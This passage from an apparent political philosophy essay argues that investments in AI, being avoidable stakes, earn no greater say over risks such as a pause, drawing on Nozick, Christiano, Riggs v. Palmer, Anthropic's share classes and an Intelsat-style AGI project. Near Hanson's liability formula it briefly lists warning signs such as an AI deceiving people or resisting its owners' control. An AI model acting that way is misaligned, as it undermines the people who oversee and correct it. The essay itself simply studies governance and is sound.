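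Cohen says that people may have excellent reasons for developing expensive tastes, but that it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab". Knight (2009) recounts that Cohen later came to think society should compensate people for some chosen tastes, if these rest on judgements about what is valuable. An AI founder could appeal to this view by saying she invested because she believed AI would cure diseases. But Cohen was still discussing compensation, so at best she would have a claim to protection, not to a greater say.

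### When one party's weight grows

Angell and Huseby reject the comparison with expensive tastes. When society pays for Louis's claret, other people have less money. But they say voting power is not scarce across issues. If you have a say in one more decision than I do, I lose nothing so long as that decision does not affect me.

Having a say in one decision doesn't reduce anyone's say in a separate one, so a Norwegian who votes on Norway's fishing quotas takes nothing from a Bolivian. But a decision about a shared risk affects everyone, and Angell and Huseby define each person's weight as a fraction of the total effect. Within one decision the fractions add up to one, so if one person's fraction grows, other people's must shrink.

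Suppose ten countries have to decide whether to pause AI development. Each has a stake of 10, so each has 10% of the votes. One of them then borrows heavily to build data centres, which raises its stake to 110. The total is now 200, so that country has 55% of the votes and the others have 5% each. It can now win every vote alone, even though the other nine have as much to lose as before.

Dilution is not always wrong. Goodin points out that voters in nineteenth-century Britain resisted extending the franchise because new voters would dilute their power, which was a bad reason to refuse. If a factory's smoke begins to reach nine more villages, the people there should get a say, and the first village's share should fall. The ten countries' complaint must therefore be that one of them changed the weights by raising its own stake, not merely that the weights changed.

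Goodin has a good explanation of why this problem seldom arises in ordinary democracies. A parliament decides many matters, and people with a lot at stake in one usually have less at stake in another, so equal votes work out fairly overall. A single-purpose body, such as a water board, has no other matters to balance these stakes against, and Goodin concedes that it might have to weight votes by stake. An international body with the power to pause AI would also be a single-purpose body.

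He adds that people would exaggerate their stakes if reporting them earned votes. An auditor could in principle catch the exaggeration, but would find none in the case of the country with the data centres, because it really would lose more from a pause.

### Legitimate stakes and bargaining

In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people should have a say in proportion to their legitimate stakes, and he applies this proportionality principle to bargains as well as votes. By legitimate stakes he means people's interests in general goods such as health, education, friendship and resources. He also holds that other people should have no power over some choices, such as whom to marry.

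In a bargain, he says, a party's stake depends mainly on how badly off it would be without a deal. A worker with no savings has a lot at stake in a job offer, while an employer with a hundred applicants has very little. A party with more resources usually has less at stake in any particular deal, because it has more to fall back on, and more bargaining power, because it can walk away. Left alone, free exchange therefore tends to give people less power the more they have at stake.

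He applies this to climate negotiations, where the average Bangladeshi has much more at stake than the average American and so, population size aside, should have more say. The frontier states may likewise have less at stake in AI if they are better able to defend themselves against its dangers. But their large investments raise their stakes, since a pause would cost them more.

Whether those investments should count depends on which stake one measures. Thomas Christiano distinguishes a party's actual stake from its *ex ante* stake, which he measures independently of who owns what. An investor's actual stake in a pause in AI development includes the shares she has bought. Her *ex ante* stake would seem to exclude them, and without them people's interests in how AI develops look much more alike. Christiano uses *ex ante* stakes to judge whole systems, such as an economy, and argues that people's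 *ex ante* stakes in such systems are roughly equal. He does not discuss AI, but it seems natural to treat the rules for frontier AI in the same way.

He comes closest to discussing self-incurred stakes when he asks about people whose earlier agreements have left them with fewer options. If they knew what they were doing, he says, the later inequality is not unfair. For instance, he would give more say to workers who are stuck with one employer, but only on the assumption that they did not get there through choices they fully understood. An AI company that signed years of computing contracts and now cannot afford to stop could not make that assumption about itself. It could still say that it has a lot to lose, but not that its weak position is unfair and that extra power should make up for it.

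The stakes of companies and states must also be translated into the stakes of people. Thomas Christiano holds that power ultimately belongs to individuals, and that one cannot add up the stakes of everyone in an American firm because their interests conflict, but he offers no alternative method. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, likewise insists that individuals, not states, are the moral units of a democracy. So a company with $500 billion of commitments does not have a $500 billion stake of its own. The stakes belong to its shareholders, lenders, staff and customers, each of whom stands to lose something, though their lives might not change very much.

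### An investor and a worker

Suppose a pause would reduce an investor's wealth from $1 billion to $500 million, and a worker's from $50,000 to $25,000. In dollars, the investor's stake is 20,000 times the worker's. But if wealth is used as a rough measure of interests in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, and f is the natural logarithm, their weights are equal. The investor's weight is ln(1,000,000,000) − ln(500,000,000) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The worker's is ln(50,000) − ln(25,000), which is also ln 2, because each would lose half their wealth and the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the amounts.

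The logarithm is a common choice in economics, but other concave functions give very different results. If f is minus one divided by wealth, the worker's weight is 20,000 times the investor's. The choice of f depends on how much priority one thinks the worse off deserve, so a theory of justice largely determines the weights.

Now suppose the investor chose part of this loss. A cautious investor with the same wealth would still have lost $100 million, because a pause would hit the whole stock market, but the other $400 million comes from a large holding in AI companies that our investor deliberately bought. Without the chosen part, the investor falls from $1 billion to $900 million and has a weight of about 0.11, so the worker now counts for more than six times as much as the investor. If stakes are measured in dollars, the same discount hardly matters, because $100 million is still 4,000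 times the worker's $25,000. Making the two stakes equal in dollars would require ignoring 99.995% of the investor's loss.

The discount should apply to the worker too. If she moved her savings into a technology fund, and the default fund would have lost only $5,000, her weight also falls to about 0.11 and the two have equal weight again.

For a billionaire who can absorb the loss, how one measures stakes matters more than whether one discounts them, but this changes for a reckless investor. Suppose another billionaire borrows so heavily to buy AI shares that a pause would leave him with $1,000. His weight is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which is twenty times the worker's, and it would grow without limit as his remaining wealth approached zero. The logarithm gives the cautious investor little weight but rewards the reckless one for risking ruin. A discount for choice removes this reward,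 because his weight measured against the cautious baseline is also 0.11.

The same could happen to a country. If a pause would cost its people half their wealth and people elsewhere 5%, each of its citizens has more than thirteen times the weight of a foreigner, even after taking logarithms. It therefore matters whether the country, or its citizens, chose the exposure.

None of these theorists explicitly states a rule for self-incurred stakes. The middle column of the table gives their own positions, and the right-hand column contains only inferences from those positions.

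| Theorists | What they hold | Inference about self-incurred stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Brighouse and Fleurbaey | Power should be proportional to stakes, and a theory of justice determines what counts as a stake. Shareholder votes are an instance. Joining voluntarily does not justify unequal power. | They count in full if justice is only about how well people's lives go, and for less if people should bear the cost of their gambles. |
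| Angell and Huseby | A person's weight is her share of a decision's total effect on people's interests. Money is a poor measure of interests, but some rich people may have more say. | They count in full, and may count heavily when somebody has built their life around AI. |
| Goodin and Tanasoca | Everyone should have the same total voting power, to divide as they like. Extra interests are like expensive tastes. | They earn no extra power overall, but an investor can spend more of an equal share on AI. |
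| Thomas Christiano | Say should be proportional to legitimate stakes. Knowingly narrowing one's later options is not unfair. | Past bets drop out if one measures stakes *ex ante*. A party that knowingly locked itself in has no claim to extra power to make up for it. |
| Cohen | Society should compensate people for disadvantages they could not avoid, but not for tastes they chose to develop. | Applied to votes, chosen stakes earn no extra weight. Unchosen ones support a claim to help, which need not be a vote. |

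## The argument that self-incurred stakes give no authority over other people's risks

If the haulier asks for extra votes because he stands to lose £300,000, the householders can answer that nobody made him buy the lorries. Most people will feel that this is a good answer, though it is less obvious why. The argument behind it, put generally enough to cover frontier AI, has three premises and a conclusion:

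1. Anyone who wants greater power over a risk to other people must be able to justify that power to them.
2. A stake that the claimant could have avoided gives those people no reason to accept a smaller say.
3. If avoidable stakes earned votes, a party could gain power over other people by raising its own exposure.
4. So avoidable stakes give nobody a greater say over that risk.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises. The third gives a separate reason for it, and may persuade someone who doubts the second. The argument applies to an investor with AI shares, but not to the accountancy firm that adopted AI only because its rivals' prices would otherwise have put it out of business.

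### Power that the people at risk could accept

People often accept pain now for a larger benefit later, as when they have an operation that lets them walk again. This makes sense because the person who suffers also benefits. If an AI company makes a fortune and a farmer dies, the harm and the benefit go to different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick based his theory of rights on this separateness between people and concluded that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". Angell and Huseby, who defend the all-affected principle that Nozick attacks, similarly suggest that autonomy rests on people's equal moral worth, which rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests for the benefit of others except in extreme cases.

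The first premise may still look too strict, because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Sobel points out in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* that if people had very strong rights against every infringement, even emitting slightly toxic pollution or flying a plane overhead would wrong them, and nobody would have much freedom left.

An airline can meet the premise, though, because the premise requires only a justification, not everyone's consent. The risk to people on the ground is tiny, and most of them benefit from air travel or could. The airline also follows safety rules that other people wrote. If it asked for extra votes on those rules because it had bought a lot of planes, people on the ground would want a much better reason.

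Someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as air traffic may feel that its developers need little justification. If Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of a takeover within a year is right, they would need a great deal. But people would be voting partly on how dangerous AI is, so a developer cannot rely on its own estimate of the danger when it asks for more votes.

A developer might instead claim greater power because it understands its models better than anyone else does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that technical expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They accept experts having more influence if they gain it by persuading people with good reasons, because voters are then still using their own judgement. They consider influence gained through threats, bribes or manipulation illegitimate. On their view, a company can therefore legitimately gain influence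 by publishing its safety tests and convincing the public, but not by threatening to move its data centres abroad.

### Nozick's borrowed bus

The suitors who want a vote on a woman's marriage come from a short passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on whether people have a right to a say in decisions that importantly affect them. In one of several other cases there, Arturo Toscanini's orchestra could make good money only while he conducted it, so if he retired most of the players would have to take worse jobs. Nozick thinks this gave them no vote on his retirement. He also asks whether Thidwick, a moose in a children's story, must stay on the wrong side of a lake because the animals living in his antlers have voted against crossing.

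In the case closest to AI, you lend a group of people your bus for a year while you are abroad. They build their lives around it and keep it in good repair. When you come back and ask for it, they claim a say in what happens to it because your decision affects them greatly. "Surely this claim is without merit", Nozick writes, and he thinks the same would be true if you had lent them a printing press and they had used it to earn a better living.

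Only some of these cases rely on the fact that people brought their dependence on themselves. To tell which, we can change that fact and see whether the verdict changes. The suitors don't choose whom they fall in love with, and they still have no vote on the marriage. If a government had assigned the musicians to Toscanini's orchestra, he could still retire, though they might have a complaint against the government. Both verdicts rest on a person's right to run their own life, so they offer little support for the claim that avoidable stakes count for less.

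The bus is different because the borrowers knew that they had it for a year and could have kept their cars. If you had instead bought and scrapped every other vehicle in the village before lending them the bus, most people would think you owed the villagers something, perhaps several months to find another bus, and some would give them a say. Nozick might not, because the bus would still be yours. But on any less strict view of property, it matters that the borrowers could have avoided depending on the bus.

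He also gives a reason for his verdict that carries over to AI. He says that if the question had come up before you lent the bus, everyone would have agreed that the decision after a year was yours alone. Suppose that in 2021 a developer had asked the rest of the world to agree in advance that it could invest as much as it liked in a technology that might kill them, and that their share of the votes on whether to stop would shrink as it invested more. It is hard to see why anybody outside the company would have agreed.

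The people at risk might have agreed to give the company votes on a pause if it would not invest otherwise and they badly wanted what it was going to build. Investors do often ask for control in return for their money. But then the company's power would come from the agreement of the people at risk, not from its stake. AI companies have also committed hundreds of billions of dollars without anybody promising them such votes.

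Relying on Nozick here is risky because he attacks the all-affected principle as a whole. He sets aside decisions that somebody else has a right to make, and acts that would violate my rights, such as killing me or cutting off my arm, and then doubts that any decisions remain in which I could claim a say. If he is right, the farmer has no claim to a vote on AI either, only a right not to be killed. A developer could even compare itself to the owner of the bus, since it owns the models and the data centres.

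That comparison fails on Nozick's own view of rights, because the owner may take back the bus but may not drive it through the borrowers' kitchen. If AI development could kill people, it is more like driving through the kitchen than like Toscanini's retirement. But a theory of rights also needs a limit on how much risk of killing someone is acceptable, and Sobel's example of the planes shows how hard that limit is to set. Where the theory can't set it, people have to settle it another way, and those in danger have a strong claim to take part.

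In Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), the political theorist Joseph Carens responds differently to Nozick's example of the suitors. He agrees that they have no vote but observes that the woman was less free than the example suggests, since the law in the early 1970s did not allow her to marry another woman. Carens separates who may decide from which options they may choose, and thinks some options should be "off the table" whoever decides. If he is right, running a 10% risk with the lives of children who cannot vote might be wrong even if every adult in the world had an equal vote and most were in favour.

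Some critics of the all-affected principle extend Nozick's point from marriages to countries and associations. Clarissa Hayward, in Fung and Gray's *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (2024), describes their view that only members should decide what an association does, just as only I should decide whom to marry. On this view, the association should consider the interests of outsiders its decisions affect, but it need not give them a vote. The philosopher Kit Wellman, for example, accepts that people have duties to foreigners but thinks they can meet those duties without giving foreigners a voice in their politics.

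A frontier company might like this view because it would deny the farmer a vote. But it would also defeat the company's claim to extra votes, since if being affected does not earn a vote, being affected more does not earn extra ones. The company could still say that it owns the technology, but that claim is based on property and does not depend on how much the company has at stake.

Carl Cohen (not G. A. Cohen) published "Have I a right to a voice in decisions that affect my life?" in 1971. Brighouse and Fleurbaey class the article as a critique of including everyone affected, but they find that most of it argues against giving those people equal power, not against giving each of them some. If they are right, Cohen's argument leaves room for unequal votes on AI without showing who should have more. Someone could use it on behalf of people with unusually large investments, or on behalf of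 people in countries that cannot defend themselves.

### Raising the stakes before a vote

Suppose two firms vote on whether to pause AI development, with votes in proportion to the money each has committed. Firm A has committed $60 billion and wants to carry on. Firm B has committed $40 billion and wants a pause, so it loses by 60% to 40%. To gain votes for a pause, B has to invest more in AI. If it doubled its commitment to $80 billion, it would win with 57% of the votes. But A expects this and doubles its own commitment to $120 billion. The vote is 60% to 40% again, and the firms have committed another $100 billion between them, so a pause would cost each of them twice as much.

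The firms' race also affects people outside the firms. Suppose they vote too, and a pause is worth $150 billion to them in total. Before the doubling, they have 150 of 250 votes, or 60%, and can pass a pause by themselves. Afterwards, they have 150 of 350, or 43%. If B now has so much to lose that it joins A in voting against the pause, the outsiders lose the vote, although they are in as much danger as before.

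A manufactured stake is one that a party creates or enlarges to gain power over a decision. If the firms double their commitments, the public's share falls by the same amount whether they did so to gain power or for ordinary business reasons, so the public's complaint does not depend on proving the firms' motive.

The same problem arises with carbon taxes. In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised taxes on car fuel and flights. In *If You Polluted, You're Included*, Paaske and Mainz consider giving people votes in such a referendum in proportion to their stakes. If a person's stake is the tax they would pay, the people who pollute most get the most votes. In their example, Vera avoids polluting wherever she can, while her equally rich cousin Paul flies to the family dinner each year and drives a hired Hummer for fun. Paul would get far more votes than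 Vera on whether to tax his flying and driving.

Paaske and Mainz object that weighting votes by emissions would make it harder to protect the climate, give everyone a reason to pollute more, and favour Paul over somebody who makes a serious effort. They cite 2020 figures showing that the average American emits 14.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average Indian 1.7, so the American would have more than eight times the Indian's say in a worldwide vote on a carbon tax. Votes in proportion to AI investment would likewise favour the countries that built frontier AI over those that decided against it.

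One might reply that Paaske and Mainz leave out most of what is at stake, since an Indian farmer may lose much more from a hotter climate than an American would lose from a tax. They leave out climate damage because it is much harder to measure than a tax bill. It reaches foreigners, children and people not yet born. A body that voted on AI would face the same difficulty. Auditors can read a company's commitments in its accounts, but there is no such record of what a farmer's life is worth to her, so the voting weights would probably reflect investors' stakes accurately and everybody else's badly.

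Firms might not spend tens of billions of dollars to win a vote, but they can raise their stakes without spending more. Suppose a developer rents $10 billion of computing a year. If a pause stops it from using the computers, it could lose at most $10 billion on a one-year contract, but up to $50 billion on a five-year contract it cannot cancel. If no pause comes, the longer contract costs it only what it would have spent anyway.

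A voting body could try to prevent this by fixing the weights at a date before anyone knew that investment would earn votes. That would keep last-minute contracts from earning votes, so the third premise depends partly on how well the rules are written. But the early investors would keep the votes their bets had earned, and other companies would have good reason to expect the next rules to reward exposure too. Anyone who objects to the early investors' votes has to rely on the second premise, that an avoidable stake gives other people no reason to accept less.

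### Whether people can create their own reasons

Suppose I have no good reason to take up the trombone. If deciding to take it up gave me one, I could make any foolish plan reasonable just by deciding on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised this problem in the 1980s for the view that intentions provide reasons. It is known as the bootstrapping objection, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

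The objection does not apply directly to investments, because an investor has changed the situation, not just made up their mind. Nobody should start building a bridge that will cost £10 million and be worth £5 million. But if the builder has foolishly spent £8 million and needs only £2 million more, the bridge is worth finishing. In the same way, a developer that has spent $50 billion on data centres may have a better reason to oppose a pause than it had before.

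If the bridge might fall on the houses below, the builder still has a reason to finish, but the £8 million gives the householders no reason to give up any of their votes on whether the work goes ahead. A company can likewise give itself a reason to continue by taking on a stake, but the people it endangers need a reason of their own to give it authority.

An American court faced a more lurid version of the problem in 1889. Elmer Palmer, aged sixteen, lived with his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. According to New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Elmer saw signs that his grandfather might change the will, and poisoned him. The will was valid, and the law, read literally, gave Elmer the property, but the court did not let him inherit. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl's opinion for the court relied on old maxims that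 nobody may profit from their own fraud or take advantage of their own wrong.

Earl also criticised a North Carolina decision that let a woman keep her widow's share of her husband's property after a court convicted her of helping to murder him. He thought she should not be able to rely on a widowhood that she had "wickedly and intentionally created". Her case is close to that of a manufactured stake, since she had brought about the fact on which her claim depended, as a company does when it signs a long contract and then asks for votes because of what it could lose.

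But investing in AI, unlike the poisoning in *Riggs*, is legal, and most investors mean no harm. New York courts also apply the rule only to wrongdoers. Farrell Fritz's *The Slayer Rule Revisited* (2012) notes that people who kill by accident or in self-defence keep their inheritance. Anyone who based the whole argument on *Riggs* would therefore have to show that each investor had done something wrong.

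The argument does not require the claimant to have done anything wrong. The people who borrowed the bus did nothing wrong, and they still have no claim to keep it. The second premise depends on whether the claimant could have avoided the stake and whether the stake gives other people a reason to accept less. Wrongdoing may matter for other questions, such as who pays for the damage, and it may justify a firmer response to a company that enlarges its stake on purpose to win a vote.

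*Riggs* still helps show what a blameless investor loses. Earl wrote that the judgment took no property from Elmer and only stopped him from gaining any by his crime. Likewise, an investor who gets no extra votes for buying AI shares keeps the shares and whatever vote she already had.

A dissenting judge in *Riggs* thought Elmer should inherit, because the legislature had specified how a person could revoke a will and the courts had no power to add another way. A treaty that gave countries votes in proportion to their AI spending, with no exception for manufactured stakes, would lead to the same dispute. The country with the data centres could point to the text, and it might well win. The drafters should therefore include the exception from the start.

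The paper might also need to address attempts to gain a greater say through other people's stakes. The New York Appellate Digest (2014) reports a case in which a man responsible for his mother-in-law's death could not inherit her estate indirectly after his wife died. An AI company can do something comparable, though not criminal, when it sells shares to teachers' pension funds and then opposes a pause on the teachers' behalf. The teachers may have a good claim to protection, but that does not give the company a greater say.

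### Children, homes and careers

Much of what people care about most comes from their own choices. Parents usually choose to have children, homeowners choose their houses, and doctors choose medicine. If chosen stakes counted for nothing, very few stakes would count. That would be a serious problem for the second premise, so each example deserves a separate look.

Nobody would tell a mother that losing her child was a risk she chose to take, but she does not need extra votes for the child to count. The child's own life is at stake, and the child never chose to be born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the whole electorate can represent children on the main political questions, so a parent of five need not have more power than someone with no children.

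The householders by the road chose their homes, but not the road. Someone who bought a house there cheaply after the council announced the route would have a much weaker complaint.

Choices about homes can also be less free than they look. Hayward describes how, for about thirty years from the mid-1930s, the US Federal Housing Administration gave lower ratings to homes in racially mixed areas. It insured the mortgages on a third of new housing at the time. White families in Detroit who wanted an FHA-insured mortgage had to buy in all-white areas, and many moved to new suburbs. In 1974 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools across district lines.

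Suppose the suburban parents had asked for extra votes on that plan because their house values depended on it. They could fairly have said that government policy had pushed them towards the suburbs, so their stake was only partly chosen. But the children in Detroit had even less choice about where they went to school. A partly chosen stake is harder to dismiss than a fully chosen one, and a voting body might well count the part that people could not have avoided. It still has to weigh that part against the stakes of people who chose nothing.

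Careers are a harder case. A radiologist may have trained for more than a decade before AI could read scans. She chose the work, and it would be callous to ignore what she could lose. Radiologists should have most of the say when their hospital decides which staff will retrain and when, because the effects fall mainly on them. But their careers should not give them extra votes on how many missed cancers to tolerate, and most patients would be alarmed if they did. The argument applies to that second decision because the risk is to other people.

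A defender of chosen stakes could say that commitment is a large part of a good life. People who spend twenty years on a company, a marriage or a cause have more to lose than people who never settle to anything, and it seems strange to treat this as carelessness. The argument doesn't depend on treating it that way. We can accept that an AI founder's loss would be great, and that she may vote to protect her life's work. But a farmer who has spent forty years improving her land has a life's work too, and she loses it if AI kills everyone. When a decision puts everyone's commitments at risk, we would need a good reason to count the founder's for more.

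Elizabeth Anderson, who raised the case of the unpaid carers, thinks that making people's claims depend on their past choices can be cruel. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she imagines an uninsured driver who negligently causes a crash. If society owes people nothing for the results of their own choices, the ambulance crew could leave him to die at the roadside. This is a strong objection to refusing protection, but one can think the driver should get treatment without thinking he should get a greater say over the speed limit.

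The objection has more force when people cannot trust the protection on offer. Suppose an international body orders a pause and promises to support a town that depends on a data centre, but can cancel the support at any time by a simple vote. The town might reasonably want power as well as a promise. A veto over cancelling the money would make the promise reliable without changing anyone else's chance of survival. A veto over the pause itself would also protect the town, but it would put everyone the pause was meant to protect at greater risk.

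### The equal say that remains

The argument rules out a greater say, but leaves people with whatever say they have for other reasons. In the earlier example of ten countries, one borrowed until it had 55% of the votes. Without the stake it created, it would still have 10%, like the others, because its people are in as much danger as anyone else. Nobody has to accept less than their neighbour under an equal say, so it does not need the special justification that a larger one does.

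Nozick would go further in one case. He says that people who choose to move to a privately founded town have no right to a say in how it is run unless the owner's rules give them one, so people can lose even their ordinary say by making a voluntary choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey disagree. They argue that criminals may forfeit some rights, but that taking away their vote is usually unjustified because political decisions will still affect them when they leave prison. If criminals should usually keep their vote, it would be odd for AI investors to lose their ordinary say because they chose to invest.

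There may be other reasons to keep developers off the small boards that would decide on a pause. Judge Earl cited an old legal example in which a law lets a man try every case that arises on his manor. Judges would read it as excluding cases to which he was a party, because it is unreasonable for anyone to "determine his own quarrel". This argument is about conflicts of interest, so it would apply equally to someone who had inherited a large AI company without choosing to own it. It also concerns who should hold an office, so a developer barred from the board could still vote for the people who appoint it.

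This equal say belongs to the people in a company, not to the company itself. If the company also had a vote because of its investments, some of those people would in effect be voting twice.

When a risk is local, ignoring a person's self-incurred stakes can leave her with no say. Suppose a fund manager in another country buys shares in the firm that would build the road past the ten houses. She does not live near it and will never drive on it, so if her shares don't count, she has no claim to a vote on the route. But she would have the same vote as the farmer on a pause in AI development.

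## Investment as a ground for votes over AI

The fund manager's shares give her votes in the firm that would build the road, though not on where the road goes. If she owns 5% of the firm, she casts 5% of the votes when it elects directors, and almost nobody objects. This is the most familiar case of people earning a say by investing money, so anyone who thinks investors should have more votes over AI might naturally start with it.

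### Why shareholders vote by shares

Shareholders get whatever remains of a firm after it has paid everybody else. Suppose the road builder is worth £10 million and owes its bank £6 million, which leaves £4 million for the shareholders. If a good decision by the shareholders raises the firm's value to £11 million, they gain the extra million and the bank still gets £6 million. If a bad one lowers it to £9 million, they lose a million and the bank loses nothing. The shareholders therefore have the best reason to decide well, and votes in proportion to shares match each shareholder's influence to what she could gain or lose.

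The bank, staff and suppliers also have a stake in the firm, but they can bargain before they deal with it. The bank, for example, can ask for security or charge more interest. This is largely why they can do without votes.

The argument weakens as the possible losses grow, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose the firm could save £2 million by building a bridge more cheaply, with a 10% chance that the bridge collapses and does £100 million of damage to the town. If it collapses, the shareholders lose their £4 million, and the town and the bank bear the rest. On average the shareholders gain £1.4 million (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4), so they have a financial reason to vote for the cheaper bridge. With the town's losses included, the average result is a loss of £8.2 million (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100). Dividing the votes differently among the shareholders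 would not help, because all of them expect to gain.

Shareholders cannot make a dangerous bridge legal by voting for it. Their votes give them power over the firm and its money, within safety laws that other people make. So the shareholder votes that Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite as an application of the proportionality principle never covered the risk that the bridge poses to the town.

Extinction would kill a frontier developer's shareholders too, so the cap on their losses matters more for disasters that people survive. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals for a week, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, and the shareholders would not have to pay the difference.

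The economist Robin Hanson has suggested making AI companies pay much more than the harm they cause when an accident shows signs of something worse. The damages would be D = (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose (with F above 1), and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improved itself, deliberately deceived people or resisted its owners' control. If the harm is $1 billion, M is $100 million, F is 2 and four signs are present, the company owes $17.6 billion. It can pay only what it has, so the law might also have to require insurance. This rule would give shareholders a stronger reason to be careful, but they would still decide how much danger other people face.

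### Money and votes at Anthropic

Even inside AI companies, votes are often not proportional to investment. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five kinds of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the ordinary vote in total |
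| E | Employees other than the founders | None | On a few matters only |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the ordinary vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the two partners would together own more than a quarter of the company after the sale, with no ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares. His figures imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company, less than Amazon would own alone, yet their single Class F share carries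 50.1% of the votes. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same voting power.

Anthropic's founders need supervoting shares because their financial stake is modest. With one vote per share, they would have only a limited say once the public had bought in, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

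The trust departs even further from the idea that exposure earns power. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", which is partly why it lets them choose most of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay.

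Investors have little reason to complain, since Anthropic warned them that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Such terms are also becoming common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Voting rights are one of the terms of an investment, and many investors will go without them if the other terms are good enough.

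Amazon's investment would give it no ordinary votes at Anthropic, where everyone involved agreed to the terms. It is hard to see why the same investment should give Amazon votes over a risk to people who never agreed to any terms.

Ordinary savers who invest through funds have a similar gap between what they could lose and what they control. They bear the loss if the shares fall, but the fund manager usually decides how to vote. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites an estimate that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

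### Intelsat's votes by use

The International Monetary Fund and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, give extra power to states that put in more money, but the example that AI researchers have developed furthest is Intelsat. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. A country's votes were based on its share of the investment, which was based on its use of the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders first estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes.

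This rule made it difficult to create a stake just to win votes, because putting in more money was not enough and a country would have had to make more telephone calls. But the members had to agree on what counted as use. They included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share by adding calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The agreement also limited what the United States could do with its majority. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members holding another 12.5% of the votes. If they had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. In 1973 a permanent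 agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites.

Allocating votes by use was reasonable for Intelsat because its users bore most of the losses. If a satellite failed, they lost money and telephone calls roughly in proportion to their use, while a farmer in a country that had not joined was no worse off than before. But a country where few people use AI could suffer as much from an engineered disease or an AI takeover as a country where everyone uses it.

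Forethought acknowledges that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites, but does not think this undermines the model. That may be right about whether the United States would agree to share control. It is less convincing about who should have the votes, since most of the people at risk would not be members.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that several governments own a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, and more cheaply. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would agree to ban the training of frontier models outside it.

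The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the world depends on them to make advanced chips. The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, half divided equally between countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by equity, but only countries could vote, and a country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board.

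The United States could make most decisions alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what goals to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders' combined 67% is just enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement without other members.

In practice the American share of the votes could be well above 52%. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so the equity reserved for non-members seems to bring profits without votes. If companies also bought the whole 23% that is for sale, only the founders' equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those 67 points, or about 78%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the only check on it would be the other founders' separate right to refuse.

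India has nearly 18% of the world's people. If every country qualified for the reserved equity, India would get about 0.9% of the total, with no vote and no seat unless it bought more. Forethought acknowledges that its choice of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

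Forethought's proposal first assigns the United States 52% of the equity and then asks it to invest in proportion, so it does not rely on investment to justify the American share. Forethought chose 52% because it thinks Washington would not accept less, and because the likely alternative is a project that Americans control completely. A country with no better option might sensibly accept this deal without believing that the United States had earned its majority.

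Forethought also does not tie the power to stop the project to equity. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. New Zealand might own 1% of the project and still have that access. Forethought includes the switches in case the United States tries to take over once AGI exists, which is a good reason to give them to countries with little money in the project.

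### Bostrom's open global investment

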